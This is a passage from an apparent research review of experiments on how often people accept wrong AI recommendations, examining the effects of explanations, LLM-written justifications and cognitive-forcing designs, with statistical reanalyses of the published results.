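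The 20% figure includes decisions by clinicians, so the rate for lay people alone may differ. Clinicians were only 150 of the 1,229 participants, but they supplied four of the ten datasets and 30% of the decisions. Berger and colleagues report that people mostly stuck with their own answers in every dataset, so that broad finding does not depend on the clinicians.

Four datasets had no first answers, so the reanalysis estimated switching by comparing advised people with a control group, case by case. If the advised group agreed with the AI less often than the control group on a case, the researchers set the switch rate to zero instead of a negative number, which raises the average. They also set it to zero when everyone in the control group already agreed with the AI, which lowers the average. The published rates don't show which effect is larger.

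The endoscopists gave their "first answers" in a session at least two weeks earlier. Doctors sometimes give a different diagnosis when they see the same case twice, and here any such change toward the AI's answer would count as following the AI.

In the headline experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 said it was unsure about 65% of the true headlines, and the reanalysis followed the original researchers in counting "unsure" as wrong. Half of the 40 headlines were true, so about 13 of the roughly 19 "wrong" recommendations gave no verdict that a person could have accepted. Some of the colonoscopy advice was "undefined" and was also counted as wrong. Including these cases can make people seem better at resisting wrong advice than they are.

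### Real and synthetic faces

Pearson and colleagues avoided most of these complications by fixing the advice in advance. Their 295 participants, recruited on Prolific, looked at 80 faces, half photographs of real people and half computer-generated. Beside each face was a card predicting whether it was real or synthetic. One group read that the predictions came from an AI, and the other read that they came from humans. In both groups, half of the predictions were right, and each face appeared with a right prediction for some participants and a wrong one for others. Participants were paid a flat £5 regardless of how well they did.

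People given guidance labelled as AI agreed with it on an average of 17.90 of the 40 faces where it was wrong (45%) and 30.50 of the 40 where it was right (76%). When the guidance was labelled as human, people agreed with it on 42% of the faces where it was wrong and 76% of those where it was right. The researchers found no significant difference between the labels in how often people agreed overall.

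Pearson and colleagues conclude that participants used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful. The gap between 76% and 45% is consistent with this conclusion but does not establish it, because anyone who can recognise a synthetic face will agree with correct guidance more often than with wrong guidance, even without seeing the guidance.

The researchers asked participants at the end how much they had used the guidance, and the answers support this simpler explanation:

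| Said they used the guidance | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 29.6 of 40 (74%) | 20.1 of 40 (50%) | 62% |
| Sometimes | 30.8 of 40 (77%) | 17.1 of 40 (43%) | 67% |
| Never | 29.6 of 40 (74%) | 14.0 of 40 (35%) | 70% |

People who said they had ignored the guidance had the widest gap, 39 points. If they remembered correctly, they can't have produced this gap by choosing when to follow the guidance. But some participants probably misremembered, because those who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it on only about 50 of the 80 faces.

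The 35% among people who ignored the guidance is also a rough estimate of how often participants make the AI's mistake on their own. It is rough because people who are good at the task may be more likely to ignore the guidance.

The study had no control group, so Pearson and colleagues compare the overall accuracy of 66% with a 67% baseline from earlier research on the same collection of faces. They find no significant difference. If unaided people are wrong on 33% of the faces, the wrong AI guidance added about 12 points of error. The paper also lists earlier participants' accuracy on the 80 faces chosen for this experiment, which averages about 71%. Against that baseline, the wrong guidance added about 16 points. Correct guidance removed errors while wrong guidance added them, so the overall figure of 66% doesn't show either effect.

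Among participants who received AI guidance, those with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real from synthetic faces. The researchers did not find this in the group with human guidance. Participants filled in the attitude questionnaire after the task, so the task may have influenced their answers.

### Advice from large language models

Most experiments on AI advice used models that choose a label, such as "genuine" or "fake". *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) dates the surge in this research to around 2020, before chatbots were in common use. Researchers have since run experiments with chatbots, but many of these don't measure how often people accept wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compares earlier designs, including one that measured the accuracy of car-buying decisions and how deeply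 people searched, and another that asked people to report their own reliance.

An experiment by Jones and colleagues comes closer to providing a usable rate. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. For one group, it argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations. The fifth conversation was the test, and participants gave a new answer after it.

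When participants had no feedback on their answers, a chatbot that had been wrong four times out of four persuaded them 48% of the time, while one that had been right every time persuaded them 38% of the time. With feedback, the figures were 21% for the chatbot that had been wrong and 67% for the one that had been right.

The 48% includes some conversations in which the chatbot argued for the correct answer, so it is not quite an overreliance rate. In two of the three groups in the first experiment, for example, the chatbot defended a false claim in 45 of 84 fifth and final conversations. But the rate for false claims alone is probably close to 48%. The researchers found that chatbots argued more successfully for true claims than for false ones only when participants were already confident of their answer, and the final question in the first two experiments was the one each participant had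 been least sure about.

Using the question participants were least certain about also helps explain why the rate is so much higher than the 20% in Berger and colleagues, since people who are nearly guessing have little reason to stick to their answer. The conversation may have contributed too. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues found that discussion was substantially more persuasive than simply stating which answer was correct. Most of the rates in this field come from experiments without discussion, so they may underestimate how often people accept wrong recommendations from a chatbot that can argue for them.

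### The same AI on different tasks

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found that people with AI usually did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI working alone, whichever was better. The later reanalysis by Berger and colleagues supports the finding that people do better with AI than without it, since advice improved accuracy among weak, middling and strong performers.

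The results varied widely between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues compared people with and without AI, and estimated that 93.8% of the variation reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The type of task and the relative skill of people and AI explained some of these differences.

One experiment varied the task while keeping the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time without AI and 69% with it. On photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time without AI and 90% with it.

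The second figure puts an upper limit on the overreliance rate, although neither figure measures that rate directly. The AI was wrong about 27% of the birds, and people with AI were wrong about only 10%. Even if all their mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, they accepted no more than 10 ÷ 27 = 37% of it. The rate could be much higher for the hotel reviews. If people followed 80% of the correct recommendations there, they must have accepted about 61% of the wrong ones to end up at 69% accuracy. An identical system could therefore plausibly produce a rate of 61% on hotel reviews and at most 37% on birds, because people can use what they know about birds to check its answers but have very little to check a hotel review against.

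Questions within one task can differ just as much. Before their main experiments, Jones and colleagues gave their 30 questions to 90 students without any AI. Only 19% answered the hardest question correctly, while 88% answered the easiest correctly. If an AI gave the wrong answer to the hardest question, 81% of people would already agree with it, compared with 12% for the easiest. Researchers who script the AI's errors can therefore greatly raise or lower the overreliance rate by choosing which questions it gets wrong, and may do so without noticing.

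### How precise is one rate?

Each block of the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues included three wrong recommendations. Suppose 85 people each see three wrong recommendations and accept 60% of them. The resulting 255 responses are not independent, because a person who accepts one wrong recommendation is more likely to accept the next. Three responses from one person therefore carry less information than one response from each of three people.

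Statisticians allow for this with a design effect, which depends on how strongly responses from the same person are correlated. With an assumed correlation of 0.4, the calculation is:

*design effect = 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 1.8*

*standard error = √(60% × 40% × 1.8 ÷ 255) = 4.1 percentage points*

*95% interval = 60% ± 1.96 × 4.1 = 60% ± 8 points*

The 255 responses carry about as much information as 142 independent ones, and the data are compatible with any rate between about 52% and 68%. If researchers compare two separate groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference is more than 11 points. The comparison could easily fail to show a significant difference even if a new interface reduced overreliance from 60% to 50%.

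The correlation of 0.4 is an assumption, and the real value may be lower. Pearson and colleagues report a standard error of 0.58 faces for wrong AI guidance. If about half of the 295 participants were in that group, their scores had a standard deviation of about 7 faces. Independent responses would have given a standard deviation of about 3, and the difference implies a correlation of roughly 0.1. With that correlation, the interval for the 85 people narrows to about 6.6 points either side. If each person had accepted all three recommendations or rejected all three, it would widen to 10.4 points either side.

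None of these intervals accounts for the choice of questions. When all 85 people see the same three wrong recommendations, the experiment has a decent sample of people but only three questions. Suppose the acceptance rate varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is modest compared with the range Jones and colleagues found in unaided accuracy. The average of three questions would then estimate the rate for questions of that kind with a margin of about 23 points either side, and recruiting another thousand people would not reduce that margin.

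### The spread between people

Very different groups can have the same mean of 60%. The table shows how many of the 85 people would accept none, one, two or all three wrong recommendations under different assumptions. The middle column uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model in which each person has their own probability of accepting.

| Wrong recommendations accepted | Everyone has the same 60% chance | Correlation of 0.4 | Everyone accepts all or none |
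|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 people | 16 people | 34 people |
| One | 25 people | 17 people | 0 people |
| Two | 37 people | 20 people | 0 people |
| All three | 18 people | 32 people | 51 people |

An organisation hires particular people to check an AI's work, so it matters how much people differ. If everyone has the same 60% chance of accepting a wrong recommendation, it hardly matters who gets the job. In the middle column, 16 of the 85 participants would catch all three errors and 32 would catch none, so choosing the right checker could help more than redesigning the screen. Mistakes would also come in runs, because someone who missed the first error would be more likely to miss the second.

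The right remedy also depends on how errors are spread across participants. A general warning might help if everyone is a little careless. But if a minority accepts nearly everything and the rest are already careful, the warning may only make the careful people reject more correct advice.

The scores in the face experiment suggest that real differences between people are large. The standard deviation is still about 6 faces out of 40, or 16 percentage points, after subtracting the variation that chance would produce. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the participants had an underlying rate below 29% or above 60%, around a mean of 45%. Need for Cognition may account for some of the differences, since Jones and colleagues found that people who scored high on it were best at resisting persuasion. A researcher who gives each person 40 wrong recommendations has a fair chance of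 identifying those who accept almost anything. If each person gets only three, someone may accept them all just because the questions were hard.

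## Do explanations make people accept more wrong recommendations?

Explanations have raised the overreliance rate in some experiments, lowered it in others and often made no measurable difference. Much depends on whether people can use the explanation to check the answer, and on how much effort that takes.

In this research, an explanation is whatever a system displays to justify a recommendation, such as highlighted words, a list of the factors that counted most or a few sentences of argument. Researchers hoped that a bad recommendation would come with a visibly bad explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a review that opens with praise and ends in criticism, which an AI wrongly labelled as positive. If the AI highlights only the praise, a careful reader will see that the highlight leaves out the ending and will reject the recommendation.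 But someone in a hurry may read only the highlighted sentence, which makes them more likely to accept the mistake than they would have been without it.

### Random highlights on hotel reviews

In 2019, Lai and Tan tested how explanations affected people trying to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI was right 87% of the time, and people with its help were right 74.6% of the time. Some participants also saw explanations, including heatmaps, which shade the words in a review. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) summarises the study as finding that people followed the AI significantly more often when it came with explanations, even when their content was random.

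Random highlights contain no information about the review, so they gave people no better reason to agree with the AI. The result combines agreement with right and wrong recommendations, so it isn't an overreliance rate. But people can't use random highlights to tell good advice from bad, so the highlights probably raised agreement with wrong recommendations too.

An experimenter who measured only accuracy could easily have mistaken this result for a success. Suppose an explanation makes people accept 10 percentage points more of the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. If the AI is right 87% of the time, they gain 8.7 points of accuracy and lose 1.3, so their accuracy rises 7.4 points without their having understood anything. Later reanalyses showed that participants in this experiment followed the AI too little, so the random heatmaps helped by making them follow it more, even though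 the heatmaps gave them no good reason to.

### When the AI is no better than the participants

Bansal and colleagues found that in eight earlier studies, explanations had brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI would have done better alone every time. To find out whether explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes, they needed an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that people could not improve their accuracy by blindly following it.

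Each participant judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for 50 book reviews, or answered 20 four-option questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers selected the reviews so that the AI was right on 84% of them, close to the 87% and 85% that unaided people had scored in a pilot. On the law school questions, the AI was right 65% of the time and unaided people 67%.

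The experiments recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk, and about 100 completed each version. Participants earned 5 cents per correct review and a 50-cent bonus if they got more than 90% right. Copying the AI would not earn them the bonus, because it was 84% accurate. After each answer, they learned whether they had been right. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for reviews and a sentence or two of argument for law-school questions.

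On the beer reviews, people working without the AI were right 82% of the time. Accuracy was 89% for people who saw the recommendation and the confidence score, and 88% for those who also saw highlights supporting the recommendation. No form of explanation was significantly better than the confidence score alone on any of the three tasks.

Explanations can make people accept many more wrong recommendations without changing overall accuracy. Bansal and colleagues report that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, highlights or arguments for the recommended answer improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so accepting 2 percentage points more of its correct recommendations would offset accepting about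 10 percentage points more of its wrong ones.

The paper shows how often people agreed with wrong advice only in a chart, but its accuracy figures give an upper limit for beer reviews. People without explanations got about 44.5 of 50 reviews right. The AI was right on only 42, so people must have rejected at least 2.5 of its eight wrong recommendations and accepted at most 69%. With explanations, the same calculation gives a maximum of 75%. The true rates were probably well below both limits, because people also reject some correct advice.

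The claim that explanations raise acceptance of wrong advice needs caution for two reasons. The paper gives no significance test for the results split by whether the AI was right. Also, the book reviews showed the opposite effect. When the AI was wrong, people who saw highlights did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because most people could spot the AI's mistakes on the book reviews. After noticing a few obvious errors, participants may have learned to rely on it less. One participant reported no longer taking the AI's advice after two incorrect answers.

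Participants' own accounts suggest why explanations seldom exposed mistakes. The researchers coded a sample of written answers about how people had used the AI. Among those who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 9% had used them to skim the text faster. A few used them to notice flaws in the AI's reasoning, as researchers had hoped. One wrote that "Marvin" (the experimenters' name for the AI) "focuses on the wrong points at times" and that this had made them cautious.

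Better explanations did not solve the problem. Pilot participants had complained that some highlights made no sense, so in some versions of the main experiment a researcher chose the phrases by hand. More people found these helpful (53% against 38% on beer reviews), but they made no more correct decisions. Another version also highlighted evidence for the other answer when the AI's confidence was low. This was a sensible approach because seven of the AI's eight mistakes on each set of reviews fell in the less confident half. People agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

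Guo and colleagues later found that misjudging when to follow the AI hurt participants' performance on the law-school test more than following it too often did.

### Predicted profits on loans

Jakubik and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation in a pilot study with 121 people on Prolific. Participants decided whether to lend money to 12 applicants, using six facts about each, such as income and credit score. The AI's recommendation was right for eight applicants and wrong for four. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw the AI's estimates of how much money they would make or lose by lending and by refusing ("predicted outcomes"). A third saw the importance of each fact in the model.

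| Shown with the recommendation | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 38.0% |
| Predicted outcomes | 70.9% | 29.1% |
| Importance of each fact | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| All participants | 64.9% | 35.1% |

Predicted outcomes appear to have raised overreliance by 8.9 points, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.14). If the three groups were about the same size, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 19. Each participant also saw only four wrong recommendations. Like Jakubik and colleagues, we treat the result as a reason to run a larger experiment.

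Accuracy was almost the same in all three groups, at 65.5% to 66.9%. People who saw predicted outcomes also accepted slightly more of the correct advice (about 84% compared with 80%), and there were twice as many correct recommendations as wrong ones. As with the beer reviews, the benefit of accepting more correct advice offset the harm of accepting more wrong advice.

The extra agreement came mainly from advice not to lend. When the display predicted a loss, people followed the recommendation 80.6% of the time, compared with 70.7% for people without explanations. The researchers had expected this because people tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, but again the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). The predicted loss was also not independent evidence for the recommendation, because the same model produced both. When the model was wrong about an applicant,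 the dollar figures contained the same error.

The list of important facts made almost no difference. It described the model as a whole, so it could not have shown people what was wrong with the advice on a particular applicant. Other studies of explanations have found similarly small changes, including rises of about 2 points in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues and in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Overreliance was slightly higher with explanations in all three cases, but the differences are too small to show that ordinary explanations do much harm.

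### Checking a path through a maze

The main evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They ran five studies with a total of 731 people on Prolific. Participants looked at a maze and had to say which of four possible exits the starting point led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

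In some versions, the suggestion came with a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake without solving the maze. The experimenters made sure that no explanation was itself misleading.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
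| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze, and whether a highlighted path appeared | The path reduced overreliance in hard mazes only |
| 2 | 170 new, 170 from study 1 | Highlighted path or written directions | Overreliance was higher with written directions |
| 3 | 31 new, 255 from studies 1 and 2 | How plainly the path showed the error | The plainest version brought overreliance to 0% |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 for each correct maze | The larger bonus reduced overreliance |
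| 5 | 76 | Price of getting the explanation | People gave up more money for explanations that saved more effort |

In study 1, easy mazes had a 10 × 10 grid, medium ones 25 × 25 and hard ones 50 × 50. Half of the participants did 30 easy and medium mazes, six with wrong suggestions. The other half did only hard mazes, which take longer, so they did 15, three with wrong suggestions. Everyone practised first and was told which practice answers were right, but got no feedback after that.

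Without explanations, people accepted far more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Explaining the suggestions with a highlighted path made no clear difference in either, although the researchers had predicted a reduction in the medium mazes. In the hard mazes, the highlighted path led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions and improved their accuracy.

The paper shows the rates in graphs and prints only the estimates from its statistical models. These estimates appear to be log odds, where the odds are the number of wrong suggestions accepted for each one rejected. If so, the difference of 1.74 in hard mazes means the odds were about 5.7 times higher without the path. If a person would accept 60% of wrong suggestions without the path, an effect of this size would lower that rate to about 21%. Across the 95% interval for the effect, the lowered rate would be between 9% and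 38%, so even the smallest effect in the interval would be a large reduction.

The results for easier mazes are much less certain. In easy mazes, the interval runs from a fivefold rise in the odds to a ninefold fall. Such a wide interval is compatible with a big difference in either direction as well as with none, though Vasconcelos and colleagues count the result as confirming their prediction of no difference. They had also kept only the easy mazes that all their testers solved unaided, so there can't have been much overreliance to reduce. In medium mazes, the best estimate is that the path cut the odds by more than half, and the interval runs from a small rise to an eightfold fall. These results don't show that explanations work only on very hard tasks.

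Study 2 replaced the highlighted line with a list of directions such as "left, up, right, up". The directions contained the same information, but people had to trace them through the maze step by step. Overreliance was higher with written directions than with highlighted paths in both medium and hard mazes, and was no different from overreliance with no explanation.

In study 3, the researchers tested how far an explanation could lower the rate of accepting wrong suggestions in hard mazes. For 16 people, the path stopped where it hit a wall. For another 15, it continued beyond the wall in blue. The group with the blue path accepted none of their 45 wrong suggestions (three per person), but with a sample this small, a true rate of a few per cent is still possible.

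A real system could hardly offer such an explanation. The experimenters knew where the path crossed a wall because they had put the mistake there. If a navigation program could detect such a mistake, its designers would make it look for another route instead of marking the mistake for the user. Still, the result shows that people reject advice when they can see that it is wrong, and that working with an AI does not make overreliance unavoidable.

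In study 4, each participant did half of the hard mazes for 1 cent per correct answer and half for 50 cents. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times higher at 1 cent. The highlighted path again reduced overreliance, and this makes the finding from study 1 more credible because the participants were new. Studies 2 and 3 provide less independent support than they appear to, because they reused the earlier participants for comparison.

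### The costs and benefits of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results as a choice about effort. A person can accept the AI's answer, which takes almost no work, or engage with the task, either by solving it alone or by checking the AI's answer. Engaging takes effort but makes a correct answer more likely. People weigh the two, perhaps without being aware of it, and do whatever seems more worthwhile. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

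*gain from checking = value of a correct answer × (chance of being right after checking − chance that the AI is right) − effort of checking*

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a person who checks is always right. Checking then raises the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points, which is worth 10 cents if the bonus is 50 cents and a fifth of a cent if the bonus is 1 cent. So more people should check when the bonus is larger, as they did in study 4.

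An explanation matters only if it changes how much effort checking takes. Suppose a person can gain 10 cents by checking the AI's suggestion for a hard maze. If solving the maze feels like 15 cents' worth of work, they accept the suggestion. If a highlighted path reduces that to 5 cents' worth, they check it. If following written directions also feels like 15 cents' worth, they still accept the suggestion. An easy maze might take 2 cents' worth of work without a path and 1 cent's worth with it, so the person would check either way. People differ in how much they dislike the work, so making checking easier should lower the overreliance rate gradually instead of switching everyone from accepting to checking.

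Study 5 tested whether people attach a value to explanations in this way. Participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, and doing one with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The offer for the second option started at 50 credits, rose when they turned it down and fell when they took it. After five choices, the researchers could estimate how many credits a person would give up for the explanation. People would give up about 19 more credits, or roughly 2 cents, for highlighted paths than for written directions, and about 17 more in medium mazes than in easy ones. This shows that people prefer explanations that save them work. But the study did not compare their choices with their own overreliance, so it's unclear whether they make the same calculation when deciding whether to accept each suggestion.

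Some of the evidence fits this account poorly. People who enjoy thinking should mind the effort of checking less, and so should need explanations less. Vasconcelos and colleagues used Need for Cognition scores to test this and did not find it in hard mazes, although an unplanned analysis of medium mazes gave some support. Participants in the first four studies, apart from the bonus study, received a flat $4, so they had no money to gain by checking. Many checked anyway, so they must have valued a correct answer for some other reason. Some said they enjoyed the mazes.

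A more serious problem is that nobody measured effort separately. Before the maze studies, the same researchers had preregistered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They expected explanations to help more with five paragraphs than with one, but saw no large effect and stopped early. They argue that the longer passages were not really harder, because many people skimmed them for key words. This may well be right, but the account can fit almost any result if researchers decide after the experiment whether a task was hard. The maze researchers interpret Bansal and colleagues' results in a similar way, suggesting that the review task was too easy and the arguments for the law-school questions were too complicated.

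### Do people take any explanation as a sign of competence?

According to another view, people don't examine most explanations. They form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and a system that gives reasons seems more competent. On this view, an explanation should raise acceptance of both right and wrong advice, regardless of its content. Buçinca and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis in their 2021 paper on cognitive forcing. It fits a 2019 experiment, cited by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations that contained no information raised people's trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones.

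| Finding | Explanations as a sign of competence | Costs and benefits of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Random explanations raised acceptance on hotel reviews | Fits | Does not fit, because checking got no easier |
| Explanations raised acceptance of wrong advice on beer reviews and law-school questions | Fits | Fits only if they made it easier to skim |
| A list of important facts made no difference on loans | Does not fit | Fits |
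| Written directions made no difference in mazes | Does not fit | Fits |
| Highlighted paths lowered acceptance of wrong advice in hard mazes | Does not fit | Fits |
| A larger bonus lowered acceptance in mazes | No prediction | Fits |

The cost-benefit account fits more rows, but four of them come from small or null results or from studies that its proponents designed to test it. Those studies were also unlikely to produce evidence for the other view. Vasconcelos and colleagues wanted to keep trust out of the experiment, so they didn't name the AI or say how accurate it was. They also called its answers "suggestions" and reminded people that they could reject them. Their pilot studies had shown that such small changes affected the results. Bansal and colleagues gave their AI a name and displayed its confidence beside every recommendation.

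The two views are also compatible. An explanation may make the AI seem more competent and also make its answer easier to check, and the overreliance rate then depends on which effect is larger. In the mazes, explanations made checking unusually easy because participants could compare them with the maze and see whether the line went through a wall. Highlighted words in a review are less help, because they do appear in the review and the reader still has to judge whether they outweigh the rest. A predicted profit helps even less, since a lay participant has nothing to compare it with.

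This suggests judging an explanation by whether someone who doubts the advice could use it to prove the advice wrong. By that standard, many common explanations should do little to reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that highlights in most image and text systems give an incomplete picture of how the model works, unlike the paths in their mazes.

### Explanations written by language models

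A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any recommendation, including one from another AI whose workings it has no access to. *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such justifications help. Participants on Prolific predicted either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A conventional model, 76% accurate on income and 62% on reoffending, gave the recommendation. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 then wrote a short analysis of how each fact about the person might have led to that recommendation.

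GPT-4 had no information about the conventional model's actual reasons. The researchers gave it the model's prediction and asked it to explain how each fact could support that prediction. In the prompt, they described the aim of the study as "enhancing human trust in AI system advice". GPT-4 was also less accurate than the conventional model. When the researchers asked it to make the predictions itself, its accuracy was 59% on income and 56% on reoffending.

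One group saw no analyses, a second saw all of them at once, and a third saw them one at a time in random order. People in the third group could stop and decide once they had seen a minimum number, which ranged from one to three. After excluding inattentive participants, the researchers had 134 people for the income task and 150 for the reoffending task. Neither way of presenting the analyses significantly changed accuracy, overreliance or underreliance on either task. The groups had only 40 to 61 people each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

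The explanations were unlikely to help people spot wrong recommendations here. GPT-4 wrote in one analysis that a felony charge makes reoffending more likely because felonies are associated with more serious criminal behaviour. This sounds equally reasonable whether or not the defendant reoffended. GPT-4 argued for every recommendation, so wrong ones came with much the same kind of argument as right ones. The analyses didn't make checking easier either, since participants had to read at least one, and in one group all seven or eight, in addition to the facts. The cost-benefit account would predict no improvement, and there was none. The competence view would predict that the fluent text raised overreliance, but there was no clear sign of that.

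A language model may be more persuasive in conversation. The chatbots that Jones and colleagues tested could respond to a participant's objections, while the analyses in Li and colleagues' experiment were fixed.

Li and colleagues then tried choosing which analyses to show. They used data from the first experiment to train a model of how each analysis affects a person's decision. For every case, a second program combined the AI's recommendation with a prediction of what the person would have decided alone into an answer more accurate than either. The system showed the analyses that seemed most likely to lead the person to that answer, and stopped when no more would help. Li and colleagues report that people in a new experiment made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong advice than when the analyses were presented in other ways.

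Even if the improvement holds up, the method does not fulfil the original hope, because people have not become any better at spotting a mistake that the system misses. Before a person sees the first analysis, the system estimates the right answer, and it then selects analyses to steer them towards it. Since GPT-4 wrote every analysis to support the AI's recommendation, the system can presumably discourage agreement only by showing the less convincing ones or none at all. People's decisions improve because the combined answer is usually better than the AI's, and they would get worse if it were not.

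## Does cognitive forcing reduce overreliance?

Cognitive forcing sometimes reduces overreliance, but it has not reliably improved people's decisions. In the best-known experiment, it lowered the overreliance rate from 64% to 48% on the first half of a two-part task. It made no clear difference to overreliance on the task as a whole, and overall accuracy stayed the same. Later experiments have found reductions in overreliance, no effect and, in one case, an increase.

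### An idea from medical diagnosis

Doctors who make a wrong diagnosis often know enough to make the right one, but they jump to a conclusion or put the facts together badly. One remedy is to teach doctors about such biases in advance. Another is to interrupt the decision itself, for example with a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" or a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative. Pat Croskerry used the term "cognitive forcing strategies" in a 2003 article on clinical decisions. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that interrupting doctors at the moment of decision improves diagnosis more than teaching them about bias.

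The reasoning behind cognitive forcing comes from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). System 1 uses shortcuts that work well for most daily decisions, and experienced doctors also use it when they recognise an illness at a glance. But the shortcuts lead to predictable mistakes, and because System 2 takes effort, people don't often switch to it.

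Buçinca and colleagues argue that designers of explanations wrongly assumed people would think analytically (System 2) about every recommendation, when people instead rely on a general impression of the AI. A forcing design interrupts that habit and makes people put some effort into checking even when, according to the cost-benefit account, they would not think it worthwhile.

An experiment on cognitive forcing has to measure how often people accept correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. If forcing makes people think, they should reject more wrong recommendations and still accept the correct ones, but if it only makes them ignore the AI, they will reject more of both.

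### Three designs for the meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs in the experiment in which 199 Mechanical Turk workers replaced ingredients in photographed meals:

- **Advice on request.** The suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button to see it. Other research had found that people can resist advice they didn't ask for.
- **First answer.** Participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers expected people to be curious about why the AI disagreed with them.
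- **Wait.** For 30 seconds, a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The idea was that people would form their own view in the meantime and then test it against the AI's explanation.

All three designs used the same explanation, which listed the ingredients the AI had recognised on the plate and the AI's four best replacements, with the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour for each. The researchers compared these designs with two ordinary ones that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. One of the ordinary designs also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Another version of the task had no AI.

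The researchers collected 663 decisions on wrong suggestions across the ordinary and forcing designs. They found no significant differences among the three forcing designs or between the two ordinary ones, so they mainly report the pooled results.

| | No AI | Explained advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing the ingredient to remove** | | | |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
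| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| **Choosing both the ingredient and its replacement** | | | |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | – | 30% | 26% |
| Right over all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right when the AI was right (calculated) | 17% | 46% | 41% |

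The calculated rows are not in the paper, but they follow from the other rows because the AI was right on exactly three-quarters of the questions. They are approximate because the published figures are rounded and statistically adjusted.

### When the AI was wrong

With explained advice, people picked the right ingredient on only 8% of the questions where the AI was wrong, compared with 49% without AI. The 8% is slightly worse than guessing, which would be right about 10% of the time. Error rates were therefore 92% with explained advice and 51% without AI, an excess error of 41 percentage points. With forcing, people were right 27% of the time, which cut the excess error by almost half, to 22 points. They would still have done much better on these questions without AI.

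The overreliance rate fell 16 points, from 64% to 48%. The paper's test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 26 points, so a reduction is likely but its size is uncertain.

People who rejected the AI's choice also chose better with forcing. With explained advice, 35% of answers differed from the AI's wrong one, and fewer than a quarter of those were right. With forcing, 53% differed, and about half of those were right. This may be because the researchers created the mistakes by having the simulated AI miss the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, which left the right answer off its list of ingredients on the plate. People who doubted the suggestion could find the right answer if they had already studied the photograph, but not if they relied on that list. If so, some of the wrong answers were a kind of omission error, which an overreliance rate does not count.

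The second half of the task gives a result less favourable to cognitive forcing. To agree with the AI completely, a participant had to remove the ingredient it suggested and add the replacement it ranked first. People did this 30% of the time with explained advice and 26% with forcing. The difference was not significant, and the data are compatible with effects from a 12-point fall to a 4-point rise. Complete agreement is also a less sensitive measure of reliance, because a participant who removed the ingredient the AI suggested but chose its second-ranked replacement followed most of the advice, yet would presumably count as having made a different mistake.

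The share of completely correct answers rose from 3% to 9%, a significant increase. Without AI advice, the share was only 18%, so wrong advice could lower it by much less than on the ingredient question.

The pooled results don't show which design a developer should choose. Advice on request can lower the overreliance rate without making anyone think harder, because a participant who never clicks the button never sees the wrong advice. If nobody clicked it, the other two designs had no effect and the three groups were the same size, the share of right ingredients would be (49% + 8% + 8%) ÷ 3 = 22%. The observed share was 27%, so hiding the advice can't explain all of the improvement, but it could explain a large part of it.

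### What happens to correct advice

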